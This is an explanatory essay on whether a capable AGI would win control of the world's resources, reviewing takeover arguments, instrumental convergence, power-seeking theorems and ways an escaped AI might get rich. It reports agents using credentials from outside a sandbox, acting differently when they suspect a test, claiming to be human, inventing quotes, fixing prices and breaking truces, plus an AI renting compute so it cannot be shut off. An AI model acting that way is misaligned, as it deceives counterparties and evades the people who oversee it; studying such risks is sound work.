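# Would a capable AGI inevitably win control of the world's resources, and would that end in domination or mass destruction?

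## The claim and its steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every task. For decades, some mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a capable enough AI would end up controlling most of the world's resources, and that people would then live under its rule or die. Some of them mean that this could happen, and others that it will.

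As of December 2026, AI has not clearly reached either level, but it is getting closer. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says that AI systems already draft legal briefs, solve advanced maths problems and diagnose illness at expert level. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In its strongest form the claim has six steps:

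1. An AGI wants more resources than its makers give it.
2. It can get them.
3. Its share grows until it holds most of what there is.
4. That share, or its sheer skill, lets it override human resistance.
5. It then dominates people or kills them.
6. Nobody can avert any of this.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A very rich AI might still lose to an army, and an AI that nobody can resist might leave people alone. An AI that is good enough at persuasion or hacking might also skip step 3 and reach step 4 without getting rich first.

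### What the words mean

Resources are anything useful for many purposes: money, computing power, energy, land, materials, labour and legal rights over any of these, such as a mining licence. Wealth extraction means moving resources from other holders to an AI or its owners, by trade, fees, fraud, theft or force. The definition includes lawful profit, such as a baker's margin on a loaf, because an AI could get very rich without breaking a law.

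Misaligned AI acts on goals that its makers or users did not intend and would reject, like a salesman who forges signatures when his boss asks for more sign-ups. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define an aligned AI, in the narrow technical sense, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Those wants need not be ethical, so an AI that loyally helps a dictator is aligned.

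Domination is a lasting state in which people live on terms that an AI or its owners set, and cannot change those terms. Tenants in a company town, where one firm owns the houses, the shop and the police, are in a somewhat similar position, though they can move away. People could live comfortably under domination. Mass destruction means the death of a large part of humanity, up to extinction. An argument that people would lose control does not show that they would die, though writers on AI risk often treat it as if it did.

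The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In Katja Grace's 2014 reading group, *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples, each of whom brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease, hostage-taking and local rebels contributed much to those victories. A later commenter replied that an AGI could recruit human factions too, and its takeover might look like a war between people. Another participant doubted that the leader would need half the world's economy, because a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern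 hemisphere, might be enough.

### Where the claim comes from

Turing gave an early version of the claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He questioned the common view that nobody can make a machine think for them. He thought thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He inferred control directly from superior ability, without explaining how the machines would acquire resources or what they would do with people afterwards.

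Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote Turing and then supply many of the intermediate steps. If cheap computing power accumulates for years before anybody can write the software for general intelligence, copies of the first such AI can spread across all that hardware and soon outnumber people. If the AI is as good as its makers at designing AI, it can also improve itself repeatedly. Such a system might quickly surpass humanity at harvesting resources, manufacturing, science and strategy. It would want resources because they help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence), even one as harmless as solving the Riemann hypothesis. People depend on those same resources and would object to losing them, so the AI would correctly see people as a threat, and they might be in no better position to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with humans.

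That is most of the argument in about a page, though Muehlhauser and Bostrom qualify several of the inferences with "might". They also reject step 6, because people will create these successors and so may be able to shape what the successors want.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, presents the argument at full length. An argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, reduces it to three premises. The first, from chapter 6, is that an early superintelligence that can improve itself would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The other two, from chapter 7, are that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that superintelligent systems, even with very different final goals, would all tend to acquire as many physical resources as possible. Chapter 8 concludes from these premises that such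 a system would take over, treating humans as mere means to its ends and bringing human civilisation to an end.

Bostrom uses the "treacherous turn", described in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, to explain why nobody would stop the AI along the way. A weak AI has reason to cooperate, and to cooperate better as it gets smarter, so its makers conclude from accurate data that smarter means safer. Once it is strong enough, it strikes. Bostrom adds that if the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. That is true almost by definition. The open question is whether an AI could reach such a position, and here Bostrom often relies on a comparison with apes. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, as the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) puts it. In an interview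 published by Oxford University Press (2014), Bostrom asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck. The image illustrates why a switch is little use against an opponent who can anticipate the attempt, but it doesn't establish that an AI would have the same advantage over people that people have over apes.

### The short versions

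People today usually debate a shorter version of the argument than the one in Bostrom's book. José Luis Ricón's outline in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* has three premises: AGI is possible and someone will develop it; it will have goals, given on purpose or by accident, that make it compete with people for resources; and it will eventually win, so that humanity goes extinct. Ricón calls the third premise "AGI dominance", and it combines steps 2 to 5.

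Ricón looked for detailed defences of that sentence and found fewer than expected. Authors often assert it, pointing to self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman powers of manipulation. Ricón suspects that part of the reason is an idea called Vingean uncertainty. You can be sure that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Someone in the tenth century who was asked how to cool a room would never have thought of air conditioning. So perhaps an AGI would find a way to win that no human can imagine, and there is no point in asking how.

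If that were right, step 2 would need no argument. Ricón doesn't accept the strong form of the claim, for good reasons. The tenth century lacked the physics behind air conditioning, whereas people today roughly know the laws of physics and something about societies. The details of an AGI's plan might be alien, but we could still recognise and study its broad moves, which would be to get resources, protect itself, find people to give orders to and perhaps build robots. Ricón therefore sets aside nanotechnology, self-improvement and mind control, and asks what an AGI could do if it merely thought fast, remembered everything and planned very well. The test case is a "Google Borg", a company of Google's size whose staff share thoughts by telepathy, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster than normal. Ricón judges that it could threaten humanity's existence given enough time. This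 is an intuition about a thought experiment, and the essay gives the system a hostile goal from the start, so it bears on whether an AGI could win but leaves open whether it would have such a goal.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the argument differently, outlining it in order to list its gaps. Her first premise is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. The second is that the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The third is that such systems, at the scale likely to exist, could take control of the future from people, by either of two routes. On the fast route, AI destroys humanity quickly through very powerful technology, clever scheming or a burst of self-improvement. On the slow route, it gradually gains power and resources, because greater intelligence makes both easier to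 get. Only the slow route requires an AI to get rich, so the fast route does not depend on step 3 of the claim.

*Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) gives a third outline, which covers four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anybody would deploy such systems anyway. On the second, Bales and colleagues add two routes that don't require an exceptionally intelligent AI. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable AIs could gain power by cooperating. People could also hand power to AI because it is convenient, as when a military lets AI run its drones. On the fourth question, which matters for step 6, they answer that some people won't believe in the danger, that companies and governments will race each other, and that a system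 may look safe until it is deployed.

### Whose AI, and how many

All of these outlines are mainly about an AI that acts for itself. But the phrase "AI takes control of the world's resources" could also describe a person or company that uses an obedient AGI to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat these as separate catastrophes, takeover and misuse, and point out that preventing one can conflict with preventing the other. Misuse on this scale needs an AI that is at least fairly well aligned, because a would-be dictator has no use for an AGI that ignores orders. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, though they think methods that don't are possible in principle.

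Of the six steps, the difference mostly affects step 1. An obedient AI need not want anything for itself, because it can act on its owner's greed. Arguments that AI systems will lack ambitions of their own therefore don't rule out this version. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue AI implausible, when the fundamental problem is the raw power that superintelligence would provide.

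In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish three settings by the strength of an AGI's rivals. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent needn't care how others treat it, and can keep whatever goal it started with, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An AGI with a few strong rivals has a reason to visibly rewrite its own goals so that others will believe its promises and threats. Where many AGIs are nearly equal and doing slightly worse than the rest means not surviving, each ends up abandoning almost all of its original goals in favour of whatever keeps it alive.

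In that third setting, step 3 could be true of AIs as a group but false of each one, because together they could own nearly everything while each has barely enough to get by. Ricón doesn't find the distinction between one system and many very interesting, since people already treat a corporation as a single agent. That reasoning holds if the AIs have the same goals, which is the case Ricón has in mind. If they don't, the claim needs a further argument that people lose even though no AI wins.

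### Possible, likely, inevitable

One coherent scenario is enough to show that AI takeover is possible. Showing that it is likely requires weighing that scenario against the others. The claim that it is inevitable is much harder to establish, because a single workable way out, at any step, refutes it.

Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems with the aim of reaching AGI, complains in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) that writers in this field keep shifting between points on that scale. He notes that Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" although, in his reading, the chapter shows only that doom is plausible. Bostrom also holds that a "wide range" of goals would lead an AI to seek things like resources. Goertzel asks whether that means 90 per cent of goals or 0.01 per cent, and says that nobody knows enough to put a number on it. His complaint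 is fair, at least about the wording, since the argument map gives Bostrom's conclusion as a "plausible default outcome", and readers can emphasise either "plausible" or "default". Bales and colleagues more plainly tell readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

The boldest recent statement of the claim is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They don't claim to know when or how, but in a passage quoted in a *Book Review* of it, they say that what happens to everyone if superintelligence arrives soon can be "an easy call". The reviewer agrees that the details are hard to foresee and calls the overall result "highly overdetermined" by default. Lawfare's reviewer regards the thesis as unproven and says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned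 AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity (Ricón's third premise), and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim step 6. Their title starts with "If", and their forecast assumes that people and countries don't change how they handle AI. They argue that if AGI is built under present conditions, the rest follows. That is a very strong claim, but someone who holds it can also believe that the outcome is entirely avoidable by not building AGI. Ricón would weaken even this claim, because an AI's odds of winning depend on the world it is in. A connected society that rents computing power to near-anonymous customers gives it many resources to use. Ricón observes that the same AGI in a small datacentre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest.

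## Why an AI would want more resources

The usual argument for step 1 is that even an AI with a harmless goal and no built-in greed would want more resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources.

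Omohundro's stock example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to get computing power to work out its moves, and money to buy chess books and lessons. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot also benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and stop others from using them. Its goal gives no weight to the people who lose the money, and in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compared such a machine to a sociopath obsessed with chess.

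Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarizes the argument: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources. He exempts "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, but thinks they don't matter for most real systems. His summary leaves out what it takes to get the resources, and much of the later dispute is about that omission.

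In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the thesis of instrumental convergence and stated it more exactly. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would cause trouble for almost everything else they want. An AI could likewise gather resources because they help it achieve other goals, without having any urge to gather them.

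The best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs metal, energy, factories, and computers to plan with. Once it has turned one mine into paperclips, a second mine is worth just as much to it. People could switch it off or change its goal, and they are also raw material, so it could harm them without hostility.

Bostrom argues that an AI with advanced technology could keep finding uses for more resources, even if it had no interest in status, which is often why people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs. It could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, such as faster thinking, backup copies or stronger defences. Gathering resources could also take very little effort, since a single spacecraft that copies itself could gradually settle a large part of the universe. But he adds that an agent without such technology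 may find that gathering resources isn't worth the effort, and that rivals of similar strength complicate its reasons in ways nobody fully understands. His case for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest for an AI with no serious rivals left, and weaker for an early AGI that still has to pay for its computers and avoid annoying people.

### Goals that have an end

The paperclip maker has an insatiable goal, meaning that more resources would always further it. Mohseni assumes insatiability in an argument about human bargaining power, and Gans models when a paperclip maker would trade or tax instead of taking everything. Many goals aren't insatiable. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first, or hoarding resources, would only delay the milk.

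Paperclips can illustrate how much the difference matters. One AI wants as many as possible, and another wants 32. If a paperclip weighs a gram, a tonne of steel makes a million. If obtaining that tonne uses energy and machine time that could have made 100,000 paperclips, the first AI gains a net 900,000 from its first tonne and the same from its thousandth. It stops only when obtaining another tonne would use enough energy and machine time to make a million paperclips.

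Bostrom uses the example of an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips, which takes 32 grams of steel, to show that even a small goal could lead to unlimited acquisition of resources. The AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that it has made 32 good paperclips, and each round of inspection and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. One round brings it to 99.9 per cent, another to 99.99 per cent, and so on. The benefit of each round shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If checking has no downside for the AI, and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to check with.

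Such an AI would want endless resources only if it assigned exactly zero penalty to using them. Suppose it treats each round of checks as being as bad as losing 0.01 percentage points of its chance of success. The first round raises that chance by 0.9 points and the second by 0.09, so both are worthwhile. The third would add only 0.009, so the AI stops. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, it would run only three more rounds. A designer could therefore do much to limit such an AI by making it count a small penalty for everything it uses.

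This doesn't make bounded goals safe. The AI can easily inspect its paperclips, but it might still be unsure whether somebody will melt them down next year, and guarding against that could take an army. Similarly, Bostrom argues that an AI that cares only about its home planet might still harvest other star systems to build defences around it. Another proposal, which goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956, is an AI that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the AI in the example could stop before its first inspection. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) doubt that this is reliably safe, because the threshold doesn't rule out extravagant plans, such as building a powerful second AI to pursue the goal.

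### When an indifferent AI takes what people use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a mathematical model to find out when an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them alone. They divide the universe into regions, one of which can represent where people live. At each step the AI acts in every region, and its actions can use resources, produce them, or both. It follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total score, summed over the final state of each region. The AI is indifferent to a region if all of the region's possible states get the same score.

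They then define a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and yields more. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Let *u* be the highest total score the AI can reach in the other regions without extra resources. If a cheap lunch in the human region would provide enough resources for a plan that scores more than *u* in those other regions, then every optimal plan takes resources from the human region.

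A further theorem shows that an AI that cares about people a little will still take their resources if it has enough to gain elsewhere. Δ*u* is the difference between the scores the AI gives to the best and the worst possible state of the human region. The AI takes resources there if they make possible a plan elsewhere worth more than *u* + Δ*u*. Suppose *u* is 100 and the human region's resources would raise the total elsewhere to 130. If Δ*u* is 20, the AI takes them, because 130 is more than 120. If Δ*u* is 40, the threshold is 140, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the AI takes them.

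They illustrate the result with a toy universe of bits, each either 0 or 1. The AI can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others have enough 0s to work on, it burns all but at most one of that region's bits. It also changes a region it cares about. For example, if a region starts as 1010 and there are no other regions to consider, the AI burns one 0 and uses the energy to turn the other into a 1, leaving three 1s and a ruined bit. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked its original pattern would lose it.

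Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI indifferent to people would leave them alone only if taking their resources used up more than it yielded. They think this is unlikely on Earth, where a square metre of land receives roughly 3 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day and holds, on average, roughly ten times that much energy in plant and animal matter. The asteroid belt has more to offer, but that would not protect people, because the AI could take from both places.

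For an AI that can take without risk, this is convincing. But the model assumes away much of what might stop a real one. A cheap lunch, by definition, involves no permanent loss, so a fight with people who could wreck the AI's data centres may not count as one. Only the final state matters in the model, so delay makes no difference, though it would matter a great deal to the milk-fetching AI. The model's AI also finds the best plan with certainty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system could do this, and that their model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would start to behave this way. They conclude that people should either avoid building powerful systems that maximise a goal, or give them a goal that makes them treat the human region as people would want.

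### Why most goals favour open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead counts goals. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents a goal. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

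They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more future rewards count. *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent's choices don't affect it. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

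One way to count goals is to take a reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. Suppose a very patient agent can go left, where it switches off for good, or right, where it can settle in either of two rooms. The three possible endings carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. Being off is the best ending in two of these, and one of the rooms is best in the other four, so going right is better for two-thirds of these goals. With nine rooms, the share rises to nine-tenths.

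The general theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Suppose that one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and that neither overlaps with the agent's other possible long-run outcomes. Then at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single outcome among many, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent about to walk into a ghost does better to turn round under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

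The important limit for step 1 is that Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI will seek power. Their measure of power can mislead too, because the option with more power isn't always the best one for most goals. In one small example, a route with a power of 2/3 is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, while a route with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only the remaining third.

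A common objection is that real AI systems don't follow optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly answers it with a theorem that extends the power-seeking result to nearly optimal policies. Current systems may be further from optimal than that, and what an agent can get depends on which plans it knows about. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. You could win by buying the right ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win, because you don't know which ticket that is.

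Another objection to the counting is that it gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, even though AI developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues concede this, but they suspect that goals without bad power-seeking incentives may be hard to specify.

### How strong the pull is

Gallow mainly objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates what would be useful to have with what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but most don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Gallow also mocks definitions of power that make it automatically useful. Free power is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are, and nobody concludes from the usefulness of free candles that superintelligent robots will collect them.

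Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than chance would suggest. If Sia has ten options, a probability above 10 per cent of choosing one of them counts as a bias, even if Sia will still probably choose something else. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe.

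Some defenders reply that acquiring things will take a superintelligence little effort, so it will bother to do so when people wouldn't. Gallow answers that effort deters only an agent that wants to avoid it, and nobody knows what Sia wants to avoid. That seems too quick, because almost any agent that needs time and energy for its own projects will want to save them, and a more capable AI should need less of both to earn the same amount of money. A better reply, from Bales and colleagues, is that AI systems won't get their desires at random, because their goals will depend on what people intend, how they train the systems and what the technology allows. This weakens both Gallow's reassurance and any alarm based on counting possible goals. If a company tells its AI to maximise profit, the AI has an insatiable goal, however rare such goals are among all possible goals.

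Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but argues that this is far from enough to show that agents would pursue it to the point where, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. He gives the example that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Very few people want to rule the world. He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish the stronger claim, and their own account largely supports him, because an agent that, in a small model with a fixed list of states, prefers not to be switched off is very different from one that disempowers everybody.

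Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result for an AI that cares a little implies that this reply works only if Thorstad's scruples and the state's goodwill, which both belong in Δ*u*, are larger than the gain from ignoring them. Modest goodwill may restrain a state that gains little by wiping out its neighbours, but it might not restrain an AI with far more to gain.

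Thorstad grants that training often gives systems slightly wrong goals, but sees no reason to expect goals bad enough to make catastrophe acceptable. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has imagined an AI told to cure cancer quickly that gives everybody tumours in order to run trials. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real power, since a system can know the right answer without acting on it.

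Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but suspects that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, note that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming President of the United States. The presidency brings enormous power, but it gets in the way if you want to play professional baseball or keep out of the news. Options are easier to rank when one includes everything the others offer, as near-total control of the world might, so the difficulty is greatest for the more modest options that an early AGI would face.

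Levinstein and Rushing think that the word "power" covers different things. The kind that matters for human survival is control over resources that people need, whereas a capable planner reliably wants a plan that still works when something goes wrong. If you are taking a bus to the airport, taxi money is useful for the trip in case the bus breaks down, but you don't need to own the taxi company. Likewise, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might seize every chip factory, or it might decide that the safest course is to preserve a healthy economy that keeps making better chips. Physical weakness could also make an AI prefer trade to conquest.

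This criticism is probably the most useful, because it shows what the answer depends on. Levinstein and Rushing can also imagine cases in which the robust plan is to take over, for example if the AI sees people as a threat to its survival or needs huge amounts of a material that they need too. Their personal estimate of the chance that an advanced AGI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence is about 25 per cent. An AI that keeps the economy healthy because it needs chips may also stop doing so once it can make them alone, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

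### What AI agents have done so far

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident in which AI agents gained unauthorized access, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2.

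Such behaviour shows that AI agents sometimes exceed the limits people set for them, much as Omohundro expected, but not that they have a lasting goal of acquiring more access. These percentages don't distinguish an agent that borrows a password for one job and then forgets it from one that is building up a stock of passwords. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be an agent that kept acquiring access after its task was over, across unrelated tasks, or at the expense of the task itself.

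The low rates for the newer models suggest that developers can reduce the tendency. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that appears unless somebody counteracts it. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Much simpler AI systems have kept gathering resources they no longer needed. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Thorstad describes another that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer, and notes that any current language model can explain what is wrong with hoarding keys. If an AGI came to value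 money or computing power in the same way, it would keep collecting them even when they served no other goal.

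## How an AI that owns nothing could acquire wealth

A new or escaped AI has no savings and can't legally own property, but somebody has to pay for the computers it runs on from the start. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, describes how an AI might rent computing power from a company and pay for it itself. Its developer could then no longer switch it off.

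An AI that owns nothing could acquire wealth by selling its work, trading, selling its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), stealing, or getting control of assets that belong to someone else.

### Selling work

To support itself by selling work, an AI needs customers, a way to collect payment, and work that sells for more than it spends on computing. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has tested this more than anyone else by having AI agents run businesses. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion* (2026), on the French site Developpez.com, the company wants the public and policymakers to know how far AI can acquire resources on its own this way.

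Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine for a year. The AI starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, haggle with them by email, restock the machine and deal with unhappy customers. When Andon Labs launched the first version in late 2024, every model failed, and the best of them wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime in progress. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the second version with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

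Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace a model would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, but a straight line through past scores is a weak basis for a forecast that long.

Real shops have been harder to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a version of Claude ran in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. At first Claude lost money, told people it was a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With newer models and better tools, the shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. Forcing the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the changes that helped most. But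 a human still had to check its purchases, other people stocked the shelves, and staff continued to fool it. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids this.

The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records a little over $14,000 in total sales, not profits, from seven AI-run vending machines.

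In spring 2026 Andon Labs then ran a larger experiment, giving an agent called Luna, also built on Claude, $100,000, a corporate card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After about five months, just over $60,000 remained, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported. Luna had taken in about $20,000 and used about $20,000 worth of Claude. It was also charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. An independent AI with the same revenue and computing costs would spend everything it earned on computing and have nothing left for rent.

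But a shop in an expensive district is a harsh test, and an AI that could choose its own business might never open one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own choosing, such as same-day funeral programmes and calls from Santa. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, from $18 to $503 each. In 77 hours they made 12 sales worth $825.91 in total and lost $2,742, before the cost of running the models (Faisal, 2026).

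Astra sold nothing but lost the least, $89 per business, because it spent little. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised so heavily that it lost $203 per business. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Three days is a short time to judge a new company, and many human founders would also have lost money by then. The test is therefore better evidence that these agents can set up a business than that they couldn't make one profitable within a year.

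Google could have ended all of the agents' sales, because every sale came through Google Ads. Identity checks and terms of service also got in the way. Astra refused to accept websites' terms on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, but Neon made one up twice. Checks like these hold back an honest agent much more than a dishonest one, so some of the agents' difficulty in earning money came from scruples that a misaligned AI might not have.

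A more capable AI would face a different limit, competition from other copies of itself. If an escaped AGI can do a lawyer's work cheaply, so can the copies its developer legally sells, and the price of that work will fall towards the cost of computing. The escaped copy would then earn little on each job unless its costs were lower than its competitors'.

### Trading

To make money by trading, an AI needs some starting money and better judgement than the other party. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a small marketplace in which Claude bargained on behalf of 69 employees, with real money and no human involvement. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports 186 deals for about $4,000 worth of goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the agents did much better in some than in others, but the participants couldn't tell. If people don't notice when they get a bad deal, a very good negotiator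 could take a little from each of them without anybody objecting.

Ruthless behaviour also seems to increase profits. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that less considerate models had made more profit in tests, according to etailment. In a competitive version of the Andon Labs simulation, several agents run vending machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors while haggling with suppliers, joined price-fixing schemes, and broke 11 truces with other agents. GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might break US competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

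None of this was large-scale trading. Rival traders have AI too, and buying a lot of something pushes up its price. Brokers and exchanges can freeze an account, and regulators can order them to. An AI that starts with a few thousand dollars would also have to multiply its money many times over to become wealthy, even if it trades brilliantly.

### Selling itself

An escaped AI with no money may still have a valuable asset in the intellectual property it embodies. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) starts from a story in which a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars on an AGI called Alice. Alice copies itself onto the internet. The copy avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping an AI under control, so it outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world.

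They doubt this story because Alpha would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources than the copy. Even if the copy grew faster, the tax would have to be very large for the copy to end up with much of the world's wealth. They compare the copy to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of what the fund has.

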